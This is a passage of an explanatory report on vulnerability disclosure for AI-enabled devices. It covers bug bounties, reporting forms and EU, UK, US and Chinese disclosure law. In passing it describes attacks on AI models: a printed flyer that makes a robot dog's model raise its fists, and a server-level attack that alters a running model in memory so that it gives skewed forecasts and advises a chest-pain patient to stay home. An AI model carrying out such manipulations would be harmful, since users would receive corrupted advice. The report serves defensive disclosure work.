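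FLARE-AI asks a few questions to classify the flaw and then shows only the fields that apply, six of which are required. The researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. They all receive it in the same machine-readable format, so their software can sort it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and how the user accessed it. Many forms don't ask about these separately.

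A researcher could send one report of the flyer attack to the robot's maker, the model's supplier and a national response team. The report would still need details that matter only for a physical machine, such as the distance to the camera. Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely, as Laflamme's experience with the Go2 report suggests, so the recipients should agree on a publication date before they get the full details.

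The experts' advice makes the form more likely to suit its users, but testing whether the form gets flaws fixed sooner would require comparing repair times for reports sent through FLARE-AI with those for similar reports sent by email.

### Nvidia's reply to the October 2026 hardware findings

Chips that run AI models raise another problem of scope, because a flaw may exist only when the customer has misconfigured the hardware. On 29 October 2026, the hardware security firm Eclypsium published a way to change a model while it runs on a server. Companies can check a model's file before loading it, but a component with enough privileges can alter the model in memory after that check, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

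In one demonstration, Eclypsium's researchers made a model assign a higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each attack could take less than a minute, according to 蕃新聞's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (2026). A similar attack on a robot maker's cloud could change how a whole fleet behaves without modifying any robot's firmware.

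The researchers used an Nvidia platform, and Nvidia helped them. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership. But 蕃新聞 reported that an Nvidia spokesperson played down the result, saying that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

Both companies may be right. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that the attacker needs access to either a processor that handles the server's data traffic or a controller for managing the server remotely, and that certain protections must be switched off. It also reports that two independent experts found the results credible. The danger therefore depends on how many servers run without the protections, which the demonstration doesn't measure. Eclypsium sells products that protect this kind of hardware, so it benefits from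 the attention.

Many bounties would probably pay nothing for such a finding, because they exclude known problems and unsafe settings. A chip maker could more fairly pay for any attack that works with the settings it ships or recommends. If the attack works only after customers switch off a protection themselves, a clear warning in the manual may be enough.

Nvidia's response is a good example of a company helping researchers while disagreeing with them about the risk. Eclypsium believes the attack could also work on other chip makers' hardware, but we can't infer from Nvidia's response how those companies would react.

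### The researcher's sum

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the Unitree G1 before he received $5,000 for his reports. Over roughly 60 working days, that comes to about $83 a day, or a little over $10 an hour. The robot costs about $20,000, four times the reward.

| Reward | Pay per day over 60 days | Left after buying a $20,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $83 | −$15,000 |
| $6,700 (the later reported total) | $112 | −$13,300 |
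| $30,000 | $500 | $10,000 |

The table probably makes the work look worse than it was. Laflamme may have worked on other things during those months, and a researcher can reuse the robot or sell it. A well-known find can also lead to a job or paid consulting. But the table also leaves out the risk of failure. A researcher with an even chance of winning $30,000 can expect $15,000 on average, less than the price of the robot.

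Lending out an expensive device may attract more researchers than raising the reward. A company that lends one $20,000 robot to six researchers in turn, for two months each, saves all six from buying one. If it raised the reward by $20,000 instead, researchers would still have to buy a robot first, and only those who found a vulnerability would receive the reward. A robot vacuum costs far less, so its maker can put most of the budget into rewards.

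The finances of a bug bounty look much better for the manufacturer. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over about three years. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security engineer. However, both companies had plenty of engineers to fix the reported flaws, and anyone can test a browser for free.

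### What higher rewards change

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate that a 1% higher reward brings 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports (an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2). If this held for large changes, doubling rewards would bring only 7% to 15% more valid reports. Sridhar and Ng suggest that many researchers also work for experience, reputation or enjoyment.

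Google's experience suggests that higher rewards have a larger effect on reports of the most serious flaws. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty, by up to 200% for the highest tier. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) found that Google then received more high-value reports. Some came from experienced participants who switched to better-paid flaws, and others came from skilled researchers new to the programme.

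The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher who reports a simple flaw for $500 would perhaps have reported it for $250. Someone deciding whether to spend three months on Google's systems or another company's has more reason to compare rewards. But Google announced its increase publicly, so some of the effect may have come from the announcement itself. Google employees also co-wrote the study.

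A robot maker can't expect Google's results, since it is less famous and researchers have to buy its product. But it can copy Google by raising only the top reward, which directs money towards flaws that expose the whole fleet without encouraging more reports about minor ones. Any increase may draw researchers away from other companies, as Maillart and colleagues found when new programmes opened, so the benefit to all users is smaller than the benefit to one company.

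Rewards for AI flaws vary widely. Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounties that publish what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a conventional one.

### DJI and the price of silence

DJI, a Chinese maker of drones and robot vacuums, has twice offered a researcher $30,000, nine years apart. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, who later worked on UniPwn, found that the company had left secret keys in public code. The keys gave access to customers' flight records and identity documents. DJI had just announced a bounty and told him his report qualified for its top reward.

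Finisterre turned the money down because he thought the contract would stop him from talking about his work without properly protecting him from a lawsuit, as he explained in *Why I Walked Away From $30,000 of DJI Bounty Money* (2017). During the negotiations, DJI's lawyers also sent him a letter that raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He published his account and the correspondence instead of signing. DJI said its terms protected confidential data and gave it time to fix flaws before publication.

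In 2026 DJI paid $30,000 for a flaw that exposed about 7,000 of its Romo vacuums. Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his own vacuum with a game controller when he discovered that he could reach other people's. The Verge published the story in February. DJI says it had already found the problem in an internal review in late January and fixed it with two updates, on 8 and 10 February.

If that account is right, DJI paid for a report of a flaw it already knew about, which most bounties don't do. The payment was still sensible, because outsiders can't check whether a company found a flaw first. A company that rejects a report as a duplicate should at least give the researcher the date and number of its internal record.

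DJI got more for its money in 2026. It paid about $4 for each exposed vacuum and avoided a second public quarrel over a contract. But two cases aren't enough to show how much the terms mattered. The press had already described the Romo flaw, so a promise of silence would have been worth little to DJI by then, whereas Finisterre still had a story that only he could tell.

A manufacturer has a fair reason to ask for silence while it writes a patch, but a much weaker one afterwards. A confidentiality clause with no end date also removes the pressure of a publication deadline, so a company could in effect pay $5,000 to leave a flaw unrepaired. Reasonable terms would let the researcher publish once the fix is out or on an agreed date, whichever comes first, and contact a coordinator or the authorities at any time. Only customers' personal data needs to stay secret permanently.

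The company should publish these terms before anyone starts work. Finisterre saw his contract only after he had reported the flaw to DJI, when he had little left to bargain with except his right to speak about it.

### Promising not to sue

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the 120 that didn't. That works out to about 54 of 168 policies, or roughly a third. The real share may be a little higher, because they sorted policies mainly by their headings and could have missed a promise under another heading.

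The difference probably comes from how detailed the companies' policies are, not from AI itself. Companies with detailed policies are more likely both to mention AI and to have asked a lawyer to write a safe harbour. A robot maker can have a lawyer write a safe harbour even if its policy doesn't mention AI.

For an AI device, the promise should cover the robot, its app and the manufacturer's cloud service, because an attack may pass through all three. It should also say what happens if a researcher accidentally sees another customer's data. A workable rule is that the company treats this as permitted if the researcher stops, reports it at once and deletes the data. Without such a rule, researchers would have the least protection when they find the most serious cloud flaws.

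A manufacturer can make this promise only for itself. If it rents servers from another company or uses another company's model, that company could still object. Prosecutors can also ignore the promise, although written permission makes it harder to argue that the researcher acted without it. The manufacturer should therefore name other companies' services in the policy and either get those companies' consent or exclude the services from the bounty.

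### Reports written by AI

AI has made triaging a bounty's reports much more work. curl, a free data-transfer program that many connected devices use, ran a bounty from 2019 until its founder, Daniel Stenberg, closed it at the end of January 2026. By then, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

In *The End of the curl Bug-Bounty* (2026), Stenberg blamed the program's end on a flood of poor reports, many of them written by AI. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. He hoped people would stop sending invented flaws if there was no money in it. curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

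This fall in quality would take up even more of a robot maker's time. Suppose an engineer needs half a day to set up a robot and test one report. If 15% of reports are real, the company spends about 3.3 working days testing reports for each real flaw it confirms, and if 5% are real, it spends ten.

By April 2026, Stenberg said he was getting fewer worthless reports and many more good ones, which took hours of his day. The end of curl's rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models had also improved, and it's unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new reports in March because flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. The programme had funded rewards for the web software project Node.js, which then paused them.

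To discourage bad reports, a robot maker can ask for a video of the attack on a real unit, with its serial number and a log from the device. These are hard to fake with a chatbot and no robot. The requirement also shuts out people who have found a flaw by reading the app's code but can't afford the hardware, so the company should offer to run the test itself for those with a good record. It could also limit newcomers to two or three open reports.

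Some of the company policies that Piao and colleagues studied require researchers to disclose that they used AI. Disclosure may help a company decide what to check first, but banning AI use would be a mistake, because most of the AI-assisted findings in Yu and colleagues' experiment were valid.

Filters don't help when the reports are good, because the company then needs more people to write patches. If it can't hire them, it should say openly that it has paused rewards for certain parts, and keep accepting reports about those parts. It should record the duplicate reports it rejects so that it can tell researchers about them.

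### When to pay

A company can pay when it has confirmed a flaw, when it has fixed it or when the flaw becomes public. If it pays after the fix, the researcher has to wait for engineers they have no influence over. The Shark flaw took 141 days from report to repair. A researcher who needs the money soon may not choose a programme with such a long delay, even if the reward is high.

Paying a bounty once the flaw is confirmed costs the company nothing extra, because it owes the money either way. It also requires the triage team to decide by a set date whether the flaw is real. Unitree paid Laflamme before he published and before it released new firmware, so a robot maker can do this.

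Companies sometimes prefer to wait until a flaw is fixed before paying, because engineers may learn during the repair that it is more or less serious than it seemed. They may also want the researcher's help with a retest. Splitting the payment addresses both concerns. With a $30,000 reward, the company could pay $24,000 within 30 days of confirming the flaw and $6,000 once the researcher has checked the patch. If the company hasn't produced a patch after 90 days, it should pay the rest anyway, because the delay isn't the researcher's fault.

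Many policies don't commit the company to a schedule. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mentioned AI promised response or repair times, compared with 31% of those that didn't mention AI. If a robot maker published how long it typically takes to pay, researchers could compare its programme with others.

### Standing bounties and hacking contests

A standing bounty is open all year, while a contest asks researchers to demonstrate their attacks on a fixed date and soon afterwards pays those who succeed. Pwn2Own Automotive, which the Zero Day Initiative has held in Tokyo every January since 2024, covers in-car entertainment systems, electric car chargers and Tesla components. Many of these targets aren't AI devices, but they combine firmware, radio links and hardware much as AI devices do.

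| Year | Previously unknown flaws | Total prizes | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | $27,000 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | $13,800 |

The falling average doesn't prove that flaws have become cheaper to find, because the organisers change the targets and prizes each year and a team may need several flaws for one attack. Even so, the contest has revealed far more flaws in three days of demonstrations than most device makers could expect from a year of reports, though the teams did nearly all the work beforehand.

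Contests avoid much of the trouble with triage. A team has to make the attack work in front of the organisers within a time limit, so a made-up report fails immediately. If the attack works, the manufacturer gets the details privately and has a deadline to fix the flaw. Teams also know the prize and the rules months in advance, and they don't have to argue with a company about severity.

The main disadvantage of a contest is that it gives researchers a reason to hold back flaws until the event. Someone who discovers a charger flaw on 1 September and keeps it for a contest on 21 January leaves the charger's users exposed for another 142 days before the manufacturer hears of it. The flaw might also be worth nothing by then, because the manufacturer could fix it by chance in an update or another team could present it first. A standing bounty is better for users because it rewards early reports.

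Contests also cover only the products and types of attack that the organisers choose, and they favour dramatic takeovers of a single machine on stage. A cloud flaw that exposes every customer's vacuum would be hard to demonstrate legally at a contest unless the manufacturer built a separate copy of its service for the event.

A robot maker could use a yearly contest to test the hardware, radio links and model, and lend teams the equipment. Its standing bounty could focus on the cloud service and the app, which change often and which researchers can test more cheaply. A company that can afford only one should probably choose the standing bounty, because flaws can appear at any time of year.

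### What a bounty can't replace

Bug bounty researchers choose what to test. They tend to pick parts that pay well or that they already understand, and they aren't paid for checking a part and finding nothing wrong. A company that receives no reports about its update channel therefore doesn't know whether a hundred people tested it or nobody did. A paid audit can show how much testing the channel received if the audit report lists the days spent on each part.

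Most outsiders also work without source code or design documents. Their skills differ from those of the original testers, so they can find flaws that an audit missed, but they may never discover a dangerous dependency between two parts of the system. The manufacturer's own engineers can find it before the first sale, when changing the circuit board is still cheap, whereas bounty researchers buy the robot when customers already have it.

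Tests that could hurt someone are also a poor fit for a bounty. A company shouldn't offer a stranger $10,000 to find out whether a mower's blades can start while a person is holding it. A laboratory with a cage, spare machines and insurance can run that test more safely, and the company can ask bounty hunters for proof with the blades removed.

A small manufacturer should pay for an audit and repair what it finds before it offers rewards. It can then invite a few researchers to a private bounty and see how many reports its staff can handle in a month. Opening the bounty to everyone makes sense only if the staff are keeping up. If nobody is free to fix flaws, the company should keep an unpaid reporting address for now and spend the reward money on an engineer.

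## What the law requires of device makers

In many markets, manufacturers must now accept reports of flaws, though running a bug bounty is still optional. The broadest such law is the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most connected products sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report attacks under the act since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties take effect on 11 December 2027. The UK, the US and China have their own rules, which differ in whom manufacturers must tell about a flaw and whether they must fix it.

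### Who the EU's Act covers

The Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, including components sold separately. This covers nearly every AI device, from robot mowers to AI chips. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so a shop that puts its brand on another company's vacuum takes on all the manufacturer's duties.

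The Act also covers a cloud service if the manufacturer is responsible for its software and the device needs it for one of its functions. Cloud flaws like those in the Shark and DJI vacuums therefore fall within its scope. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that an attacker could exploit. It doesn't mention AI models, but a model that lets a flyer make a robot dog raise its fists would probably qualify.

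Cars, medical devices and certified aircraft are outside the Act because they have their own rules. It also excludes products developed only for defence.

Importers must check that a product complies before they sell it, and must tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of. But an online marketplace that only connects buyers with a foreign seller doesn't have an importer's duties. This could mean that no one has those duties for products from the little-known brands that are least likely to have a reporting channel.

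### Reporting flaws that attackers are using

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability to the authorities once they have reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used it. A researcher's report doesn't trigger this duty. The European Parliament and Council write in the Act's preamble that flaws found in good-faith testing should be exempt. SharkNinja, for example, wouldn't have had to report the flaw that tokay0 found unless someone else had used it in an attack.

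The reporting duty applies to products already in people's homes. It also continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to July 2026 European Commission guidance described in *CRA reporting obligations* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Companies don't have to search their old products for past attacks, but a customer complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting.

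The manufacturer files its report on a website that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened on the day the duty began. The report goes to ENISA and one national response team, which forwards it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer must work out which national team to choose, and a wrong choice may invalidate the report (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

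### An exploited flaw in a robot vacuum

Suppose a Chinese company sells a robot vacuum across the EU. It has no European office, but its authorised representative is in Germany, so it reports to the German response team. On a Monday morning, a customer sends the company a recording of a stranger talking through the vacuum, and the company confirms from its logs that someone broke in through its cloud service.

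| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 10:00 | The company learns of the attack | Information for affected owners, including how to protect themselves |
| Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 | The early warning is due (24 hours) | Notice of the exploited flaw and the EU countries where it knows the vacuum is on sale |
| Thursday 4 March, 10:00 | The fuller notification is due (72 hours) | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any protective steps |
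| Wednesday 10 March | The company repairs its cloud service | Nothing yet, but the final clock starts |
| Wednesday 24 March | The final report is due (14 days after the repair) | The flaw's severity and impact, details of the repair and anything known about the attacker |

None of these deadlines applies to the repair. If the company took until 1 September to fix the service, its final report would be due on 15 September. The national team can ask for progress reports in the meantime.

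A temporary measure could bring forward the deadline for the final report. If the company switched off remote camera access on 3 March, the report would be due on 17 March, because the Act sets the deadline at 14 days from any "corrective or mitigating measure". ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions only corrective measures, such as a patch. The company would be safer reporting by 17 March.

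The Act doesn't set a number of hours for warning owners. If the company takes too long, the response team may warn them itself.

### Duties from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also keep a list of the software components in each product, test its security regularly, and fix flaws "without delay" with free updates. This support must last at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. A mower with an outdated component and a publicly known flaw, like Hookii's, could then be illegal to sell if an attacker could exploit that flaw in practice.

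Every manufacturer will also have to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, and adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure. Hypershell's answer that it wasn't pursuing such reports would be hard to reconcile with these duties. But the Act doesn't set a deadline for answering a researcher, and regulators and courts will have to decide whether a repair that takes 141 days, as Shark's did, counts as "without delay".

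These duties won't cover a vacuum that the manufacturer put on the EU market before that date, unless someone substantially modifies it later. The Act would require the manufacturer to report an attack on such a vacuum, but not to fix the flaw.

*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) explains that the Act lets most manufacturers assess their own products. The Act lists some riskier products, such as security cameras, smart door locks and certain connected toys, but even their manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment by following official European standards. Robot vacuums aren't on the list, although many carry a camera around the home. A vacuum that contains a listed component, such as a security chip, doesn't need a stricter assessment for that reason alone.

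### The UK's published response times

The UK's rules for consumer products took effect on 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Manufacturers must publish a contact for security reports and state when a reporter will get an acknowledgement and status updates. They must also say how long they will provide security updates, and they can't give every unit the same default password.

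The UK goes further than the EU on replies to researchers, because a researcher can hold the manufacturer to its published times for acknowledging a report and sending updates. But the manufacturer chooses those times, and it doesn't have to fix the flaw.

Panesar and colleagues checked popular manufacturers whose products were sold at three British retailers and found that all of them had disclosure policies. The rules may help explain this, but well-known brands tend to have such policies in other countries too.

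### US medical devices and the Cyber Trust Mark

The US has had an equivalent federal law for connected medical devices since March 2023, but has none for home robots. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that wants approval for a new device must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure. It must also list the device's software components and release patches on a regular schedule, or sooner for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

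The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews these applications, recommends that companies include a report on penetration testing that states how independent the testers were, what they tested and how long they spent. This guidance isn't binding and doesn't set a minimum number of days, but the agency can use the report to see when a test was too short. For example, an applicant that spent three person-days on a surgical robot would have to explain why that was enough.

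For consumer products, the US chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which manufacturers could display after an accredited laboratory had tested a product. Neenan (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the programme in June 2025 over the Chinese connections of UL Solutions, the testing company due to run it. CTIA Certification, another company chosen to help administer the label, left in August, according to the FCC. UL Solutions withdrew in December.

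In April 2026, the FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator of its labelling programme, but the two still had to finalise how the programme would work. Even once the label is available, a manufacturer that ignores researchers can decide not to apply for it.

### China's two-day rule

China's rules require manufacturers to tell the government about far more flaws than the EU's do. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, a manufacturer that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has used the flaw in an attack. The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics and the affected versions.

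The manufacturer must also keep a channel open for reporting flaws and must repair them promptly. The rules encourage it to pay rewards for reports, but they don't set a deadline for repairs or for answering researchers.

The same regulations restrict people who look for flaws. These researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must first assess this with the manufacturer and report to the authorities. They also can't give unpublished details to organisations or people abroad, except the product's manufacturer.

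Together, these restrictions remove two of the main ways to pressure an uncooperative company. For example, a researcher in China who finds a flaw in an American company's robot vacuum is allowed to tell the company. But if the company ignores the report, the researcher can't take the details to a coordinator in the US or threaten to publish them after 90 days.

### Contact between Chinese robot makers and foreign researchers

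Many consumer robots come from China, so foreign researchers often have to report flaws to Chinese companies. The regulations do not forbid those companies from receiving or answering these reports. While the rules were in force, Unitree worked with Laflamme and DJI paid a researcher abroad.

But foreign researchers can't limit a report to the company, because the two-day rule requires the company to pass it to the ministry. Under that rule, Unitree should have sent the ministry the details of Laflamme and Ruikai's first Go2 flaw around the start of November 2025, when owners still had no patch. It isn't publicly known whether it did.

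The Chinese and EU rules may also conflict. The EU requires a Chinese manufacturer to send information about an exploited flaw to a European response team, often before a patch exists. China bans sharing such details abroad, but the ban appears in an article about people who find and publish flaws, so it may not apply to a manufacturer reporting on its own product. However, the article has no explicit exception for foreign authorities.

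Claims about the effects of the rules are more speculative. In its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022, Microsoft argued that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new reporting duty. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares reports of flaws with other bodies, including some connected to China's intelligence services. This shows that intelligence services could get the information, but not that they used a particular report in an attack.

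It is also unclear whether the rules discourage foreign researchers from contacting Chinese companies. AHA! published a Unitree flaw without warning the company, but gave Unitree's past hostility as the reason, not Chinese law. Hypershell also didn't cite the law when it refused reports. A survey of researchers who decided not to report a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer would be better evidence than either case.

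### How the rules address the two obstacles

The table compares what each set of rules requires. The Cyber Trust Mark column describes the planned programme, which applies only to manufacturers that ask for the label.

| Does it require... | EU, from December 2027 | UK | US medical devices | US Cyber Trust Mark | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting channel? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
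| An answer to the researcher? | No set time | Yes, within times the manufacturer chooses | No set time | No set time | No set time |
| A fix? | Yes, "without delay" | No | Yes, fastest for critical flaws | Support for updates | Yes, promptly |
| Independent testing? | Only for some riskier products | No | No, but the FDA asks about independence | Yes | No |
| A minimum test effort? | No | No | No, but the FDA asks how long tests took | No | No |
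| Access for researchers? | No | No | No | No | No |

All five at least partly address uncooperative manufacturers by requiring a way to report flaws. They do much less about short audits. The EU's Act requires "effective and regular tests", which a manufacturer could reasonably read as either five person-days or fifty.

The EU could get more information about testing without requiring a minimum amount of it. Manufacturers already have to keep test reports in their technical documentation, which the authorities can demand. If those reports had to state the person-days spent on each part of the device, as a good audit report does, an inspector could see, for example, that nobody had tested a vacuum's update channel.

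Researchers also get little help with access. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list of software components or lend anyone a robot. The Act allows bug bounties but doesn't require them, and it only encourages EU countries to protect researchers from prosecution. But it lets anyone report a flaw to a national response team, which could help when a company doesn't answer. ENISA's new website doesn't accept these voluntary reports yet, according to Markovic, so researchers have to contact a team directly.

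### Enforcement so far

EU countries will be able to fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, they can't impose these fines until December 2027, more than a year after the duty to report attacks began.

From then on, national authorities can also order unsafe products off the market and carry out coordinated inspections, for which they may buy products under a false identity. These inspections could provide some of the independent testing that the Act doesn't require before sale.

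There don't seem to be any public figures yet on how many reports ENISA's website has received. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of how well the website works aren't due until September 2028.

In the UK, the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

China provided an early example of enforcement in December 2021, when the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used across the internet, and told its American developers. Chinese media reported that Alibaba Cloud hadn't told the ministry promptly. Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, but the suspension signalled that the ministry expected to hear about such flaws early.

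In the US, one of the clearest penalties over a medical company's security came under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws. Illumina denied the allegations.

### The risk of spreading unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating its Act, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour deadline. They warned that dozens of government bodies would receive information about unpatched flaws, and that intelligence agencies could misuse this information or hackers could steal it. If a vacuum is sold in all 27 EU countries, 27 national teams may learn about a flaw in it, as well as ENISA and the authorities that inspect products.

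The final Act reduces this risk. Manufacturers have to report only flaws that somebody has already exploited, and the early warning needs hardly any technical detail. A response team can also delay forwarding a report, for instance if a patch is nearly ready or the manufacturer and a researcher have agreed on a publication date. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025.

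These protections don't fully answer the objection. One attacker may know about a flaw that others don't, and the Act's articles on reporting don't forbid governments from using the reports for intelligence work. Banning that use would address much of the experts' concern without slowing warnings. The objection applies more strongly to China's rules, which cover every flaw a manufacturer learns of, including those that no attacker has found.

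### The burden on small manufacturers

A small robot maker may have nobody on duty when an attack comes to light on a Saturday. Filling in the reporting form is probably easier than working out which products are affected. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State argues in *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) that many manufacturers don't know exactly what software their products contain, so they would struggle to establish within hours whether a flaw affects them. Finite State sells tools for this problem, but the outdated component in Hookii's mower suggests that the problem is real.

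The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, although the later deadlines still apply to them. It also requires national response teams to offer them a helpdesk. Most small companies will probably need to report rarely, since the duty covers only exploited flaws. The component list that becomes compulsory in 2027 should also make it quicker to check whether a flaw affects a product.

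Larger companies complain about overlapping laws. If the attack on the vacuum exposed recordings from people's homes, the manufacturer might also have to notify a data protection authority, with a different form and deadline. In its position paper *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks for one website, one form and matching deadlines.

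The EU may grant part of this request through a proposed law, the Digital Omnibus, which would let companies report an incident once and have the information passed to every relevant authority (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still need to reach an agreement with the Parliament. Until then, a small manufacturer can save time by deciding in advance who will file each report, registering that person on ENISA's website and preparing a warning for its customers.
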